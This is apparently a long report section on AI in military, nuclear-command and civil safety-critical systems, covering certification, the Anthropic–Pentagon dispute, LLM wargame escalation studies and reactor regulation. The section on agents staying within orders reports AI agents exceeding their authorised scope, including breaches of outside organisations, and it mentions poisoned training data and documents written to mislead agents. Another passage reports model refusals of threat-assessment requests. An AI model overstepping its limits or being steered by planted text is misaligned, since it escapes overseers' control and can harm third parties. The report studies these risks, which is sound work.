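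### Khlaaf and West's argument

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argue that commercial models are lowering the safety standards that armed forces have long applied to their equipment. The argument of Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, runs roughly as follows:

1. How much risk to life is tolerable is a political question, which legislatures and regulators should settle in public.
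2. Engineers can show that a system meets the limit only for a specific use in specific conditions.
3. AI companies offer evidence of another kind, such as scores on general tests and "red-teaming", in which testers try to provoke harmful output.
4. The companies and their supporters justify rapid adoption by a race with China, so in practice the companies decide which risks are acceptable.
5. Armed forces that accept this evidence field systems that would fail the usual assessment, and civil standards may later sink to the same level.

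For the first step, Khlaaf and West follow Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis during the Cold War. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. He thought that in a democracy the expert's job ends with measuring the risk. For the second step, they point to aviation, where regulators approve a specific aircraft design against specific requirements and have no test for vehicles in general.

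They also cite the safety integrity levels (SILs) for equipment that is needed only occasionally. At SIL 1, the equipment may fail up to 10% of the times it is needed, and at SIL 4 no more than 0.01%. By the earlier rule for failure-free trials, showing with 95% confidence that equipment meets these limits takes about 30 trials for SIL 1 and 30,000 for SIL 4. A score of 95% on a general examination can't be placed on this scale, because nobody has said what harm the 5% of wrong answers would cause.

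Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) observe in *Mind the Gap* that military engineering requires a record of every part's origin, whereas developers train commercial models on material from across the web and on feedback from many workers. An enemy could plant altered examples in the web material or the feedback. Attacks developed on a public model may also work against a military version built on it. Khlaaf and colleagues suggest that armed forces may need separate models, but add that these would still make mistakes. They quote the US Navy's chief information officer, Jane Rathbun, who said that commercial models have "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operational use.

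Errors can also build up when one model's output feeds another. Khlaaf and West cite Israel's use of commercial models to transcribe and translate intercepted conversations in Gaza, although such models perform worse in Arabic than in English. If transcription, translation and summary are each right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent and uncorrected, all three steps will be right only about 86% of the time.

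The second step of the argument is sound and matters most for safety. The history behind the first step is more complicated than Khlaaf and West suggest. Regulators set aviation's limit by rough arithmetic rather than public debate, and the main American military standard avoids failure probabilities for software, so it is hard to show that a numerical limit has been relaxed. Khlaaf and West make a better case that the evidence has become weaker, though they do not measure a particular military model against a limit.

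They also reject human performance as a standard, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. But an army that replaces tired translators with a model still needs to know whether the model mistranslates more often than they did. The comparison is still useful, though the difference in how humans and AI fail is a reason to study the worst errors as well as the average. Their claim that neural networks cannot solve tasks outside their training data is too strong for current models, but the argument does not depend on it.

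### Assessing the use instead of the model

Defenders of military use can agree that nobody can certify a general-purpose model for everything, and propose assessing each use separately. The Pentagon's software rules require this. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that each part of the department must determine the risks of each AI-enabled capability for its particular use, verify its performance before deployment and monitor it afterwards.

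That would largely answer Khlaaf and West if uses stayed fixed. A team could test a translation model on 3,000 intercepted messages in one dialect whose meanings are known, and learn a good deal about its errors. But a text box makes it easy for users to try other tasks, and suppliers often replace their models. If a headquarters uses one model for 40 tasks and the supplier issues a new version every quarter, testing each version with 3,000 trials per task would take 480,000 trials a year.

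Confining models to low-harm work, such as sorting travel claims or drafting maintenance schedules, avoids much of this testing. However, people can later reuse a model's text for riskier work. A summary of a village's history may do no harm in a briefing, but then support a strike when someone pastes it into a target file a month later. The restriction works only if the software marks model-written text and keeps it out of files for which nobody has approved it.

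Keeping a person in charge of a decision helps to the extent that the person catches errors, which is unusually hard with summaries. A reader can check a summary's sentences against their sources, but can find what it left out only by reading the originals, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary. An army could measure the problem by planting a decisive fact in each of several sets of documents and counting how often the summaries omit it.

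### Anthropic and the Department of War

The dispute between Anthropic and the department began over a contract. The department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused two uses: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, by which it meant weapons that select and engage targets with no person involved. Amodei wrote that partly autonomous weapons, like those in Ukraine, are vital, and that fully autonomous ones may one day be necessary too. He objected that current models are "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons. He said he had offered joint research to improve their reliability and that the department had not accepted.

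The department gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on 27 February 2026 to give way, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Sean Parnell, the department's spokesman, said the department had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons, but would not let a supplier jeopardise critical operations. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that legal wording in the department's last offer would have let it disregard the safeguards at will. Fortune added that the two sides might mean different things by "autonomous".

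Anthropic continued to refuse, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. On 3 March, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, and the courts have reached opposite results on them.

One law defines a supply chain risk as an adversary who may sabotage or subvert a system. Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, blocked the measures against Anthropic in March. She wrote that the department "could just stop using Claude" if the chain of command was the worry, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. In August, she called the government's record "slim" in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). MeriTalk reported that she found the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic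 for its speech and denied it due process, but left the department free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

The other law is broader and covers anyone who could deny, disrupt or manipulate a system. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation two to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to withhold functions the department considered necessary. The court did not doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds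 Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

Under that ruling, the department can remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department, but other federal agencies can still buy it. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely, because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

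On 20 November Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said on television that Anthropic was still "definitely" a risk. He complained that its terms barred battle management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost of coverage of the interview. Those limits go well beyond the two Amodei described in February, so the parties seem to disagree even about what the company forbids.

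### The best case for each side

The department can argue that a refusal is a kind of failure. If a headquarters relies on a model to sort warnings of attack, and the model refuses to process one because it describes violence, people may die. The worry has some basis. The court record describes Claude refusing requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence, according to PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an article on a conservative site. Anthropic later developed a version for national security work, but kept its two restrictions. Nobody can list in advance everything that a general-purpose model will refuse or get wrong.

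The department's other argument is that voters can hold a president accountable by removing them from office, but cannot remove a supplier's chief executive. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* adds that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it does not intend sabotage.

One argument for Anthropic's position is that safety engineers want makers to say what their products cannot safely do. Aircraft manufacturers publish limits on speed, weight and weather, and a customer who dislikes them can buy another aircraft. "Lawful" is also a different standard from "safe enough", because a use can be legal in principle while the equipment is too unreliable for it. Seventeen former national security officials supported the company in October. They argue that the department announced its conclusion before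 doing the required analysis, and that developers will stop building safeguards if any safeguard the department dislikes can lead to a designation (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*).

The courts interpreted procurement law and the Constitution, but did not determine whether a language model can choose targets reliably or who should decide that. Amodei's statement gives no error rate or test result for target selection. His conclusion is still reasonable if the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to use the system, as it does in civil aviation, because nobody has published evidence that a language model can do this reliably. The department's need for a dependable supplier is also reasonable, but it could have met that need by buying from another company, without a designation that also affects contractors.

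### Whether an agent stays within its orders

A capable agent may do a task well and still do something nobody authorised. Military orders limit which systems a subordinate may enter, which areas are open to attack and who must approve what. They also leave gaps, which officers fill using their training and common sense. An agent told to find out what is inside a building might search databases that nobody mentioned, because the order did not rule them out.

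AI laboratories' own agents overstepped the limits set for them in 2026. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August, attributes a July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to OpenAI's agents. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic had disclosed that its models breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

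These cases show that leading models can exceed their authority, which gives some support to Anthropic's caution about weapons. They are much weaker evidence of how often a military agent would do so. Some of the tests concerned hacking, where breaking into systems is the skill being tested, and an agent that can only read reports has fewer ways to do damage. Military use could also be worse than the tests, because an enemy can write documents to mislead any agent that reads them, and secrecy leaves fewer outsiders to notice a breach.

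Even after 3,000 independent test tasks without a breach, an army that ran 10,000 such tasks a day could not rule out as many as ten breaches a day.

Access controls offer better protection than written instructions. An agent that has been told not to fire may still do so if it is connected to a weapon, and removing the connection prevents this. Rail interlocking works on the same principle, but no signaller has ever searched for ways round it at the speed of a computer, as an agent might with a military barrier. Some orders also cannot be expressed as access controls. These controls can keep an agent out of a database, but, like Arkin's governor, they cannot assess a target that has not been correctly identified.

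The Associated Press reported in June that Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, said he could imagine AI determining targets, but that people would need confidence that it would "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered". In a memorandum that month, President Trump told the military to adopt AI faster while ensuring that it respects the chain of command. For an agent, this requires limits that engineers have built in and tested, because the risk of losing a career, which can deter people from disobeying, does not apply to it.

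### AI-written code

Language models also write ordinary software, including software for machines that contain no learned component. Safety engineers can assess this software more easily than a learned component because a person can read it, trace it to requirements and test it line by line. An inspector can therefore apply DO-178C to it much as if a person had written it. The model's opacity matters less because the model is not part of the finished product.

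The Pentagon's rules on "Accelerated Mission Software", in force since 8 September 2026, treat AI-generated code as "unverified input" that must pass the same kinds of review and security testing as code written by hand. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical or security-critical functions, and the developers remain fully accountable for the result. MeriTalk reports that the review requirement also covers automated tests written by AI. Teams must also record which models, versions and significant datasets they used. This record would help to trace a fault shared by several programs to one model, though it cannot show everything the supplier trained the model on.

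When AI writes code, the weak point is the reviewers' time, as it is with target lists. Suppose a team can carefully review 2,000 lines of code a day and used to write 1,500. If AI raises the output to 10,000, the team must leave most of the new code waiting or read it less carefully. Subtle errors are easy to miss in code that looks competent, so a team could plant known faults to measure how many its reviewers catch.

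If the same model writes both a program and its tests, one misunderstanding of a requirement can enter both, and the program will pass, much as the signallers' check on the Cambrian line matched the error and so missed it. For AI-written code, the independent checking that DO-178C requires at the higher levels has to cover where the tests came from as well as who signs them off.

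## Nuclear warning, command and launch

Language models and other learned components are also getting closer to use in the systems that would warn of a nuclear attack and transmit an order to respond. These systems are usually called nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) describes the rule behind the American system as "always/never". The weapons must always work when the president orders their use, and nobody must ever be able to use them without that order. These two requirements can conflict, because a lock that stops a rogue officer can also delay a lawful order.

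### Five functions

"AI in nuclear command" can refer to at least five jobs, and the dangerous errors differ from one to the next.

| Function | Dangerous errors | Possible role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting an attack | Reporting missiles that do not exist, or missing real ones | Sifting satellite and radar data |
| Assessing it | Taking a test or a research rocket for an attack | Comparing sources, estimating size and targets |
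| Advising leaders | Leaving out an option, or making a guess look certain | Summarising intelligence, drafting options |
| Carrying orders | Losing a real order, or delivering a false one | Routing messages around damaged links |
| Deciding to launch | Starting a nuclear war by mistake | None, according to nearly all states and experts |

Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) write in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* that the debate has centred on warning, targeting and decision support. Armed forces disclose little about which learned components are already in service. The clearest official statement of intent comes from General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces. Hays quotes his March 2025 testimony that the command will use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". Cotton also promised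 to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions. "Informing" covers warning and advice, but Cotton did not say what the human must be able to check at those stages.

Perimeter, a Soviet system from the 1980s that Russia reportedly still maintains, comes closest of any known system to delegating a nuclear launch to a machine. By most accounts it uses programmed rules. Once leaders had switched it on in a crisis, it would check for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and for a loss of contact with the high command. If it detected both, it would pass launch authority to a few officers in a bunker, who would decide whether to send the launch order.

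### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado and at other command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack. Data from a test scenario had got into the live computers. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations directly and learned that the stations had detected nothing. They dismissed the alarm after about six minutes, by which time fighters had taken off.

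On 3 June 1980, American displays again showed incoming missiles, in numbers that kept changing and differed between command posts. Bomber crews started their engines, but the sensors had again detected nothing. A failed 46-cent computer chip was putting 2s into routine messages where the missile count should have been zero, and the fault recurred three days later.

The third alarm came from the sensors of a new Soviet satellite system called Oko, which on 26 September 1983 reported one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had only minutes to respond and no confirmation from ground radars, which could not yet have detected the missiles. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm because he distrusted the new system and reasoned that the United States would not start a war with five missiles. Investigators later concluded that the satellites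 had registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket flames.

People often cite these cases to show that a person is a safeguard, and the cases support that claim under some conditions. The American officers had sensor data that had not passed through the faulty computers, and enough time to ask for it. Petrov had much less to go on, and later said that he had been only about half sure. His reasoning would also have failed against a real attack that began with a few missiles. If he had passed on the warning, other officers and the Soviet leaders would still have had to decide what to do, so he was not the only barrier. Three successes are also weak evidence that officers are reliable, because officers who caught only 37% of such alarms would still catch three in a row about 5% of the time.

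Better sensors would not have prevented the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, because the existing sensors were right and the errors arose later in the system. Simple programmed checks would have helped, such as a barrier between test data and live displays, or a code to detect corrupted messages. Better analysis might have prevented the 1983 false alarm, which was caused by sunlight on clouds. A learned detector could have recognised the effect if its training data had included that alignment of sun, cloud and satellite, but the system was new and its engineers had not foreseen it.

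An assessment can also be wrong when the sensors are working correctly. In January 1995, Russian radar detected a real rocket rising off Norway, and President Boris Yeltsin's officers activated the case that he would use to authorise a nuclear response. Scientists had launched the rocket to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia in advance, but the message had not reached the radar crew, who could not have determined the rocket's purpose even from a sharper radar picture.

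### Why most alarms would be false

No country has been attacked with nuclear missiles, and the only two nuclear attacks, in 1945, each came from a single aircraft. A model can learn what a launch looks like from the many records of missile tests, space launches and conventional strikes. But it can learn what a large nuclear attack looks like only from simulations, which contain their designers' guesses about the enemy. Su and colleagues note that there have also been too few nuclear crises to train a model that advises leaders. They say this forces developers to rely on large language models, though developers could also choose not to build such an adviser.

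Because attacks are rare, even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms, as it can when looking for a few fighters in a large population. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an attack is one in 1,000 per year, and that the system detects every attack and gives one false alarm in ten years. If it checks for an attack every minute, it is right more than 99.9999% of the time, yet it gives about 100 false alarms for every real one. For half of its alarms to be real, it could give only one false alarm in 1,000 years, and showing with 95% confidence that its rate was this low would take about 3,000 years without a false alarm.

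A 1980 report by Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater counted about 3,700 alarms from American warning systems in 18 months, none of them caused by an attack. Staff dismissed most of the alarms as routine, evaluated 147 as possible attacks, and raised the alert level of some forces four times.

Requiring a second kind of sensor to agree greatly reduces false alarms if the two fail independently. Two systems that each give one false alarm in ten years would do so within ten minutes of each other only about once in 2.6 million years. That calculation would not have applied to the 1979 error, because the test data entered a computer that displayed the results from all the sensors. A learned model that merges every source into one assessment could create the same single point of failure.

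The likelihood that an alarm is real also depends on politics. If leaders put the chance of attack during one tense week at one in 100, then by their estimate about 84% of that week's alarms from the same system would be real. The one-in-100 estimate comes from people's judgement of the enemy's intentions, not from the detector. If leaders overestimate the danger, they will believe a false alarm when it can do the most harm.

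### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested how language models behave in nuclear crises by having them play national leaders. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), an early study of this kind, had one model play all eight imaginary countries in each run, for 14 simulated days. The model chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack, and was not told that the world was simulated. The researchers ran each of five models ten times in each of three scenarios.

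In simulations by Rivera and colleagues, GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat did so in about 0.1% to 0.2% of their actions, even in the scenario that began without a conflict. GPT-4-Base, which lacked the later training that makes models follow instructions and avoid harm, did so in about 7%. It once justified an attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." The researchers found sudden jumps in escalation that they could not predict. They called their work a proof of concept.

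*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and a more elaborate game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. They played 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options. Payne had scored these from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for strategic nuclear war, but the models saw only the descriptions. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5% to 15% chance that an "accident" would push it one to three steps higher.

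Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of games and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76%. Each model played 14 times, counting its game against itself as two.

| Share of each model's 14 plays that reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 or higher ("tactical use") | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| 850 or higher ("strategic threat") | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| 1,000 (strategic nuclear war) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

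Only Gemini chose strategic nuclear war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the accident rule raised choices that were already extreme. No model chose any of the eight options for concession or surrender. GPT-5.2 changed most with the setting, reaching level 450 in one of its six plays without a deadline and in all eight plays with a deadline.

The 95% figure may include games in which a side threatened a nuclear attack but nobody carried one out. Payne counts every choice at level 450 or above as tactical use, but the options at 850 and 950 are threats against cities, not strikes.

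### What the games can predict

The rules and prompts of Payne's game favoured escalation. The side that escalated further in a turn gained territory in proportion to the difference in escalation, so a concession usually meant losing ground. In one scenario, the prompt for both leaders included the warning that failing to strike first "means certain destruction". Another included a reference to the taboo on nuclear weapons and the line "all options must be considered". The scenarios differed in plot as well as deadline, so Payne cannot fully separate the effects of plot and time pressure. People did not play the same game, so there is no human baseline for the 95% figure.

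A critique on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that aggression was associated with winning and that the rules forced jumps in escalation. It also says the models did not attack population centres in over 95% of games. That is correct for deliberate attacks, which occurred in only one game in 21, but not if accidents are counted.

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) offers some evidence that the design of a wargame affects escalation more than the choice of model does. In the study's wargame, two nuclear-armed countries in a border dispute avoided war, even after one received new tactical weapons. Nuclear use began only when the researchers gave that country the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms. They ran each version only a few times, and the players wrote their own moves instead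 of choosing from a menu. League and Dawson say their results cannot settle the question.

Another explanation is the text the models were trained on. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, observe that published nuclear strategy contains much more about threats and resolve than about accepting defeat. Governments also publicly overstate their readiness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while their private doubts rarely reach the training data. Panda and Reddie object to treating games between models as forecasts of human wars, because such games provide data only about models.

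That objection does not settle how a model would behave as an adviser. If the goals given to a model cause the escalation, the risk remains, because a headquarters in a crisis would probably give its software a goal too. The person who writes the prompt would then influence the advice without appearing in any chain of command.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models for advice on 151 expert-written scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of answers, though it was also the model most likely to recommend no escalation. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North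 Korea.

These rates are far below Payne's, but the studies measure different things. Jensen and colleagues asked single questions, whereas Payne counted any game with at least one nuclear choice over many turns. A player with an independent 10% chance of making a nuclear choice on each turn would make at least one in 88% of 20-turn games.

Inconsistency is the more troubling result for an adviser. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times with the options reordered, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis prompts. They ran the models at a setting that allows random variation. Removing that variation would make the advice repeatable without making it right. Language can also affect the advice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) used a game in which only one side has nuclear weapons and launching is always the winning move. According to Jensen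 and colleagues' summary, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

These experiments give good reason not to treat a model's recommendation as settled expert opinion, since it can change when the wording or the stated goal changes, or when the model is asked again. None of them estimates the chance that AI will cause a nuclear war.

### The case for limited use, and the case against

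The strongest argument for AI in nuclear warning is that it could give leaders more time to decide. A missile from a Russian silo takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast may take less than half that. If detection and assessment take eight minutes and software halves that, leaders gain four minutes to think or telephone the other side. Software could also reduce false alarms by comparing raw sensor data with what the displays show, though part of this work needs no machine learning. Such a check would have exposed the errors of 1979 and 1980.

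Machine learning may be easiest to use safely in communications. A learned component could choose routes for messages when an attack or jamming has cut the usual links, while conventional cryptographic equipment checks that each order is genuine. A poor choice of route could then delay an order but could not create one. Such a delay would still weaken the "always" half of the rule, so engineers would need a programmed backup.

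However, leaders may place too much confidence in a system that has never faced a real attack, and automation bias may be strongest when they have no time to check. The four minutes may also disappear. Su and colleagues warn that a state that fears falling behind may automate more of its nuclear forces or move to launch on warning, which means firing after sensors report an attack but before any warhead lands. Its leaders would then depend more on the warning being right. Fear of missing a stealthy attack adds to the risk of a mistaken launch, because more sensitive detectors usually produce more false alarms.

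AI in conventional forces can affect nuclear decisions even if nobody connects a model to a nuclear weapon. Drones or precise missiles guided by AI could threaten a rival's command posts and radars, and its leaders might feel they must fire before they lose the ability to. Information can also pass between conventional and nuclear systems. Hays writes that the new NC3 must fit with the Pentagon's wider project to link the sensors and commanders of all its services. A model that summarises troop movements for a conventional headquarters might then contribute to an assessment that a nuclear attack is coming, although its developers tested it for a less dangerous job and promises about the launch decision do not cover it.

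### Commitments on human control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. The United States, Britain and France made that commitment jointly in 2022. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, the first such joint statement by the United States and China.

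Section 1638 of the US defence act for 2025 says that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including "the principle requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision. Hays describes the section as a policy statement, and it sets no test that a system must pass. In 2023, Representative Ted Lieu and Senator Edward Markey introduced a stricter bill to prohibit autonomous nuclear launch, but it did not become law in that Congress.

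The UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI in December 2024 and another on the risks of AI in nuclear command a year later. The United States and Russia were among the few countries that voted against the second. Assembly resolutions do not bind states. Reuters reported that 35 of the 85 countries at a February 2026 summit in Spain on military AI endorsed a non-binding declaration on its responsible use, but the United States and China did not.

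In these commitments, states agree on the launch decision but address much less of the work that leads up to it. Su and colleagues find that states have not yet defined which specific actions must stay under human oversight. If a president with six minutes to decide receives a false assessment from software and orders a launch, the decision is still under human control in the sense of the Lima statement. States also have no agreed way to check what a rival's warning software does, and no government is likely to show its software to outsiders.

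### Where the comparison with aviation and rail ends

Aviation and rail became safe partly by investigating accidents and changing designs. Nuclear command has a record of false alarms, much of it secret, but no mistaken launch to learn from, and the first might leave few people able to investigate it. The absence of a mistaken launch is also weak evidence that the risk is low. If the risk had been constant over the roughly 65 years that missile warning systems have existed, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that the chance of a mistaken launch was below about 5% a year.

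Nuclear command and aviation also differ in what failure rate is acceptable. Aviation regulators can accept a very small rate of catastrophic failures because each one kills a limited number of people and flying continues. Weapon designers have a numerical limit for accidental detonation, but nobody has published an accepted rate for accidental nuclear war. If one such war every 10,000 years killed hundreds of millions of people, the average would still be tens of thousands of deaths a year.

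Designers can reduce how much depends on any single warning. A country whose submarines would survive a first strike can wait until warheads land before deciding whether to retaliate, and waiting is the closest thing it has to a safe state. Leaders who rely on missiles in vulnerable silos are under pressure to launch before the warheads land, and a more accurate detector does not make the silos less vulnerable.

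## Nuclear power, public infrastructure, policing and borders

Civil uses of machine learning can also need special care, even where a mistake would kill few people or none, if they involve coercive power, harm that spreads through a network, or limits on disclosure. Police can arrest a man because software matched his face to a photograph. A fault in one part of a power grid can cut off homes hundreds of miles away. Reactor operators and border agencies keep some details of their systems secret, often for good reasons, so fewer outsiders can find faults in them.

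### Harm to life and harm to rights

A man held overnight in a cell because of a false match has lost his liberty, and other people may lose privacy, equal treatment or a fair hearing. Safety engineers usually measure harm by deaths, injuries and damage, which leaves out these losses, so they would require little rigour from the matching software.

A more accurate system can do more harm to rights, as when police use face recognition to list everyone at a lawful protest. Average error rates can also hide differences between groups. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face-recognition algorithms and found that many produced false matches 10 to 100 times more often for some groups, including Asian and African American people, than for white people.

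A court can free someone who was wrongly arrested and award them compensation, but only if they learn what the software did and can challenge it. Disclosure is therefore part of the protection, whereas a train's brakes protect passengers who don't know how they work. Police could usefully count false arrests per 1,000 searches, but nobody has agreed on a tolerable rate, and the lawfulness of an arrest depends on whether officers had good enough reasons to arrest that particular person.

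### Control and protection in a nuclear power station

A reactor's control system adjusts its power, temperature and pressure during normal operation. A separate protection system's main function is to shut the reactor down when a measurement passes a preset limit. Emergency cooling, a containment building and evacuation plans are further layers of protection. Engineers call this defence in depth, because each layer should still work when another has failed.

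If a reactor's protection system is needed D times a year and fails on a fraction p of those occasions, it fails D × p times a year on average. If it is needed once every two years and fails once in 10,000 times, it fails on average once in 20,000 years. The figure p must still hold when the control system has caused the problem, so designers keep the control and protection systems separate. If both used the same sensor, a fault in it could cause the control system to push the reactor towards danger and prevent the protection system from detecting it.

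*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), by the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), states that no method exists to quantify an AI component's failure probability, p. Levy and Perl have since proposed a statistical tool, but its estimates are least reliable at very low failure rates. The regulators add that engineers should prefer the simplest technology that does the job, because they can analyse how it fails. A trip at a preset limit is very simple, so a learned replacement would need a large advantage to justify its complexity.

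The three regulators have not banned learned components from reactor protection, but the need to justify their use keeps them out. The regulators' paper, which is not formal guidance, says AI would be "very challenging to justify" where the consequences of failure are high enough.

British practice shows why that burden is hard to meet. The makers of a computer-based safety system must show that their development work was excellent, and an independent team must then build confidence in the finished product. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study by the safety consultancy Adelard for the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), finds that learned components do badly on both requirements, because there is no settled good practice for developing them and independent testers can see little beyond their inputs and outputs. It concludes that such components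 cannot currently match the reliability of conventional software.

The paper does not conclude that nuclear sites should avoid fallible machines. British law asks operators to make risks as low as reasonably practicable, and a fallible machine can sometimes do that. The three regulators give the example of work in a glove box, a sealed cabinet for handling radioactive material. A robot might damage the box, but that risk may be negligible compared with the radiation dose the robot spares workers.

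### What the regulators allow

The three regulators separate uses by how much harm a failure could do and by whether anyone can check the output before acting on it. Engineers have time to check a proposed design or maintenance plan, but they would not have time to check every adjustment a learned controller made to a running reactor.

Robots and inspection offer some of the clearest benefits. *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), Adelard's earlier study for ONR, mentions an autonomous robot that surveyed radiation in a former laboratory at Sellafield, a site in north-west England. In May, ONR (2026) reported on a seven-month project with companies including Rolls-Royce Submarines and the builders of the Hinkley Point C power station. The participants examined two uses of learned image recognition in inspection and monitoring, and concluded that Britain's rules can accommodate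 AI. The project consisted of workshops on four industry examples and had no formal regulatory standing, so it is weak evidence of how well the models work on a live site.

Maintenance advice can be riskier than it looks. The three regulators imagine a model that recommends less maintenance on a plant's turbine. The turbine then shuts down unnecessarily more often, and each time the reactor's protection system may have to act. Even with no change to that system, if calls on it rose from one every two years to two a year, its expected failures in the earlier example would rise from one in 20,000 years to one in 5,000.

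Reactor operators may find it hard to judge whether to trust advice from a machine-learning model. They can memorise the logic of a conventional circuit and check one instrument against another, but a learned model has no logic they can memorise. In an international exercise run by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, participants considered a model that spots anomalies in live plant data. According to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026), they saw promise in earlier warnings, but judged that explaining the model's output would not be enough for uses with serious safety consequences. They wanted rules or physics models to corroborate it. They also considered using AI to justify running a plant closer to its limits, which could use up the safety margin gained from better monitoring.

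Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) proposes starting with maintenance forecasts, alarm sorting and chat-style assistants. A later stage could include a learned function that shuts down the reactor, with a conventional system or an operator as backup. If either system can shut down the reactor alone, the conventional one still provides protection when the learned one misses a fault. The learned system could still cause outages by shutting down the reactor needlessly, and the arrangement would lose its value if the operator later relaxed the conventional limits because the learned system seemed good. Adelard accepts that AI may never be feasible for some safety-critical uses.

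In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) checked its regulations and more than 500 guides, and found them "generally sufficient" for AI. On the NRC page that reports this, last reviewed in November 2026, "super intelligence" is used for AI in general, including models that sort event reports. Nuclear Engineering International describes gaps in the guides, some of which were written on the assumption that people will carry out periodic tests by hand, or will be in the control room and need clean air. In Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025), Matt Dennis of the NRC said that verifying explainability was "more nuanced".

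### Electricity and water

Grid operators mostly use learned models for forecasting and inspection. Britain's system operator has used solar forecasts from the non-profit Open Climate Fix, whose models track clouds in satellite images. Utilities use image recognition to find damaged equipment and trees too close to power lines. Water companies use learned models to detect the sound of leaking pipes. The French grid operator RTE has run competitions in which learned agents control a simulated network, but this research is far from putting an agent in control of a real network.

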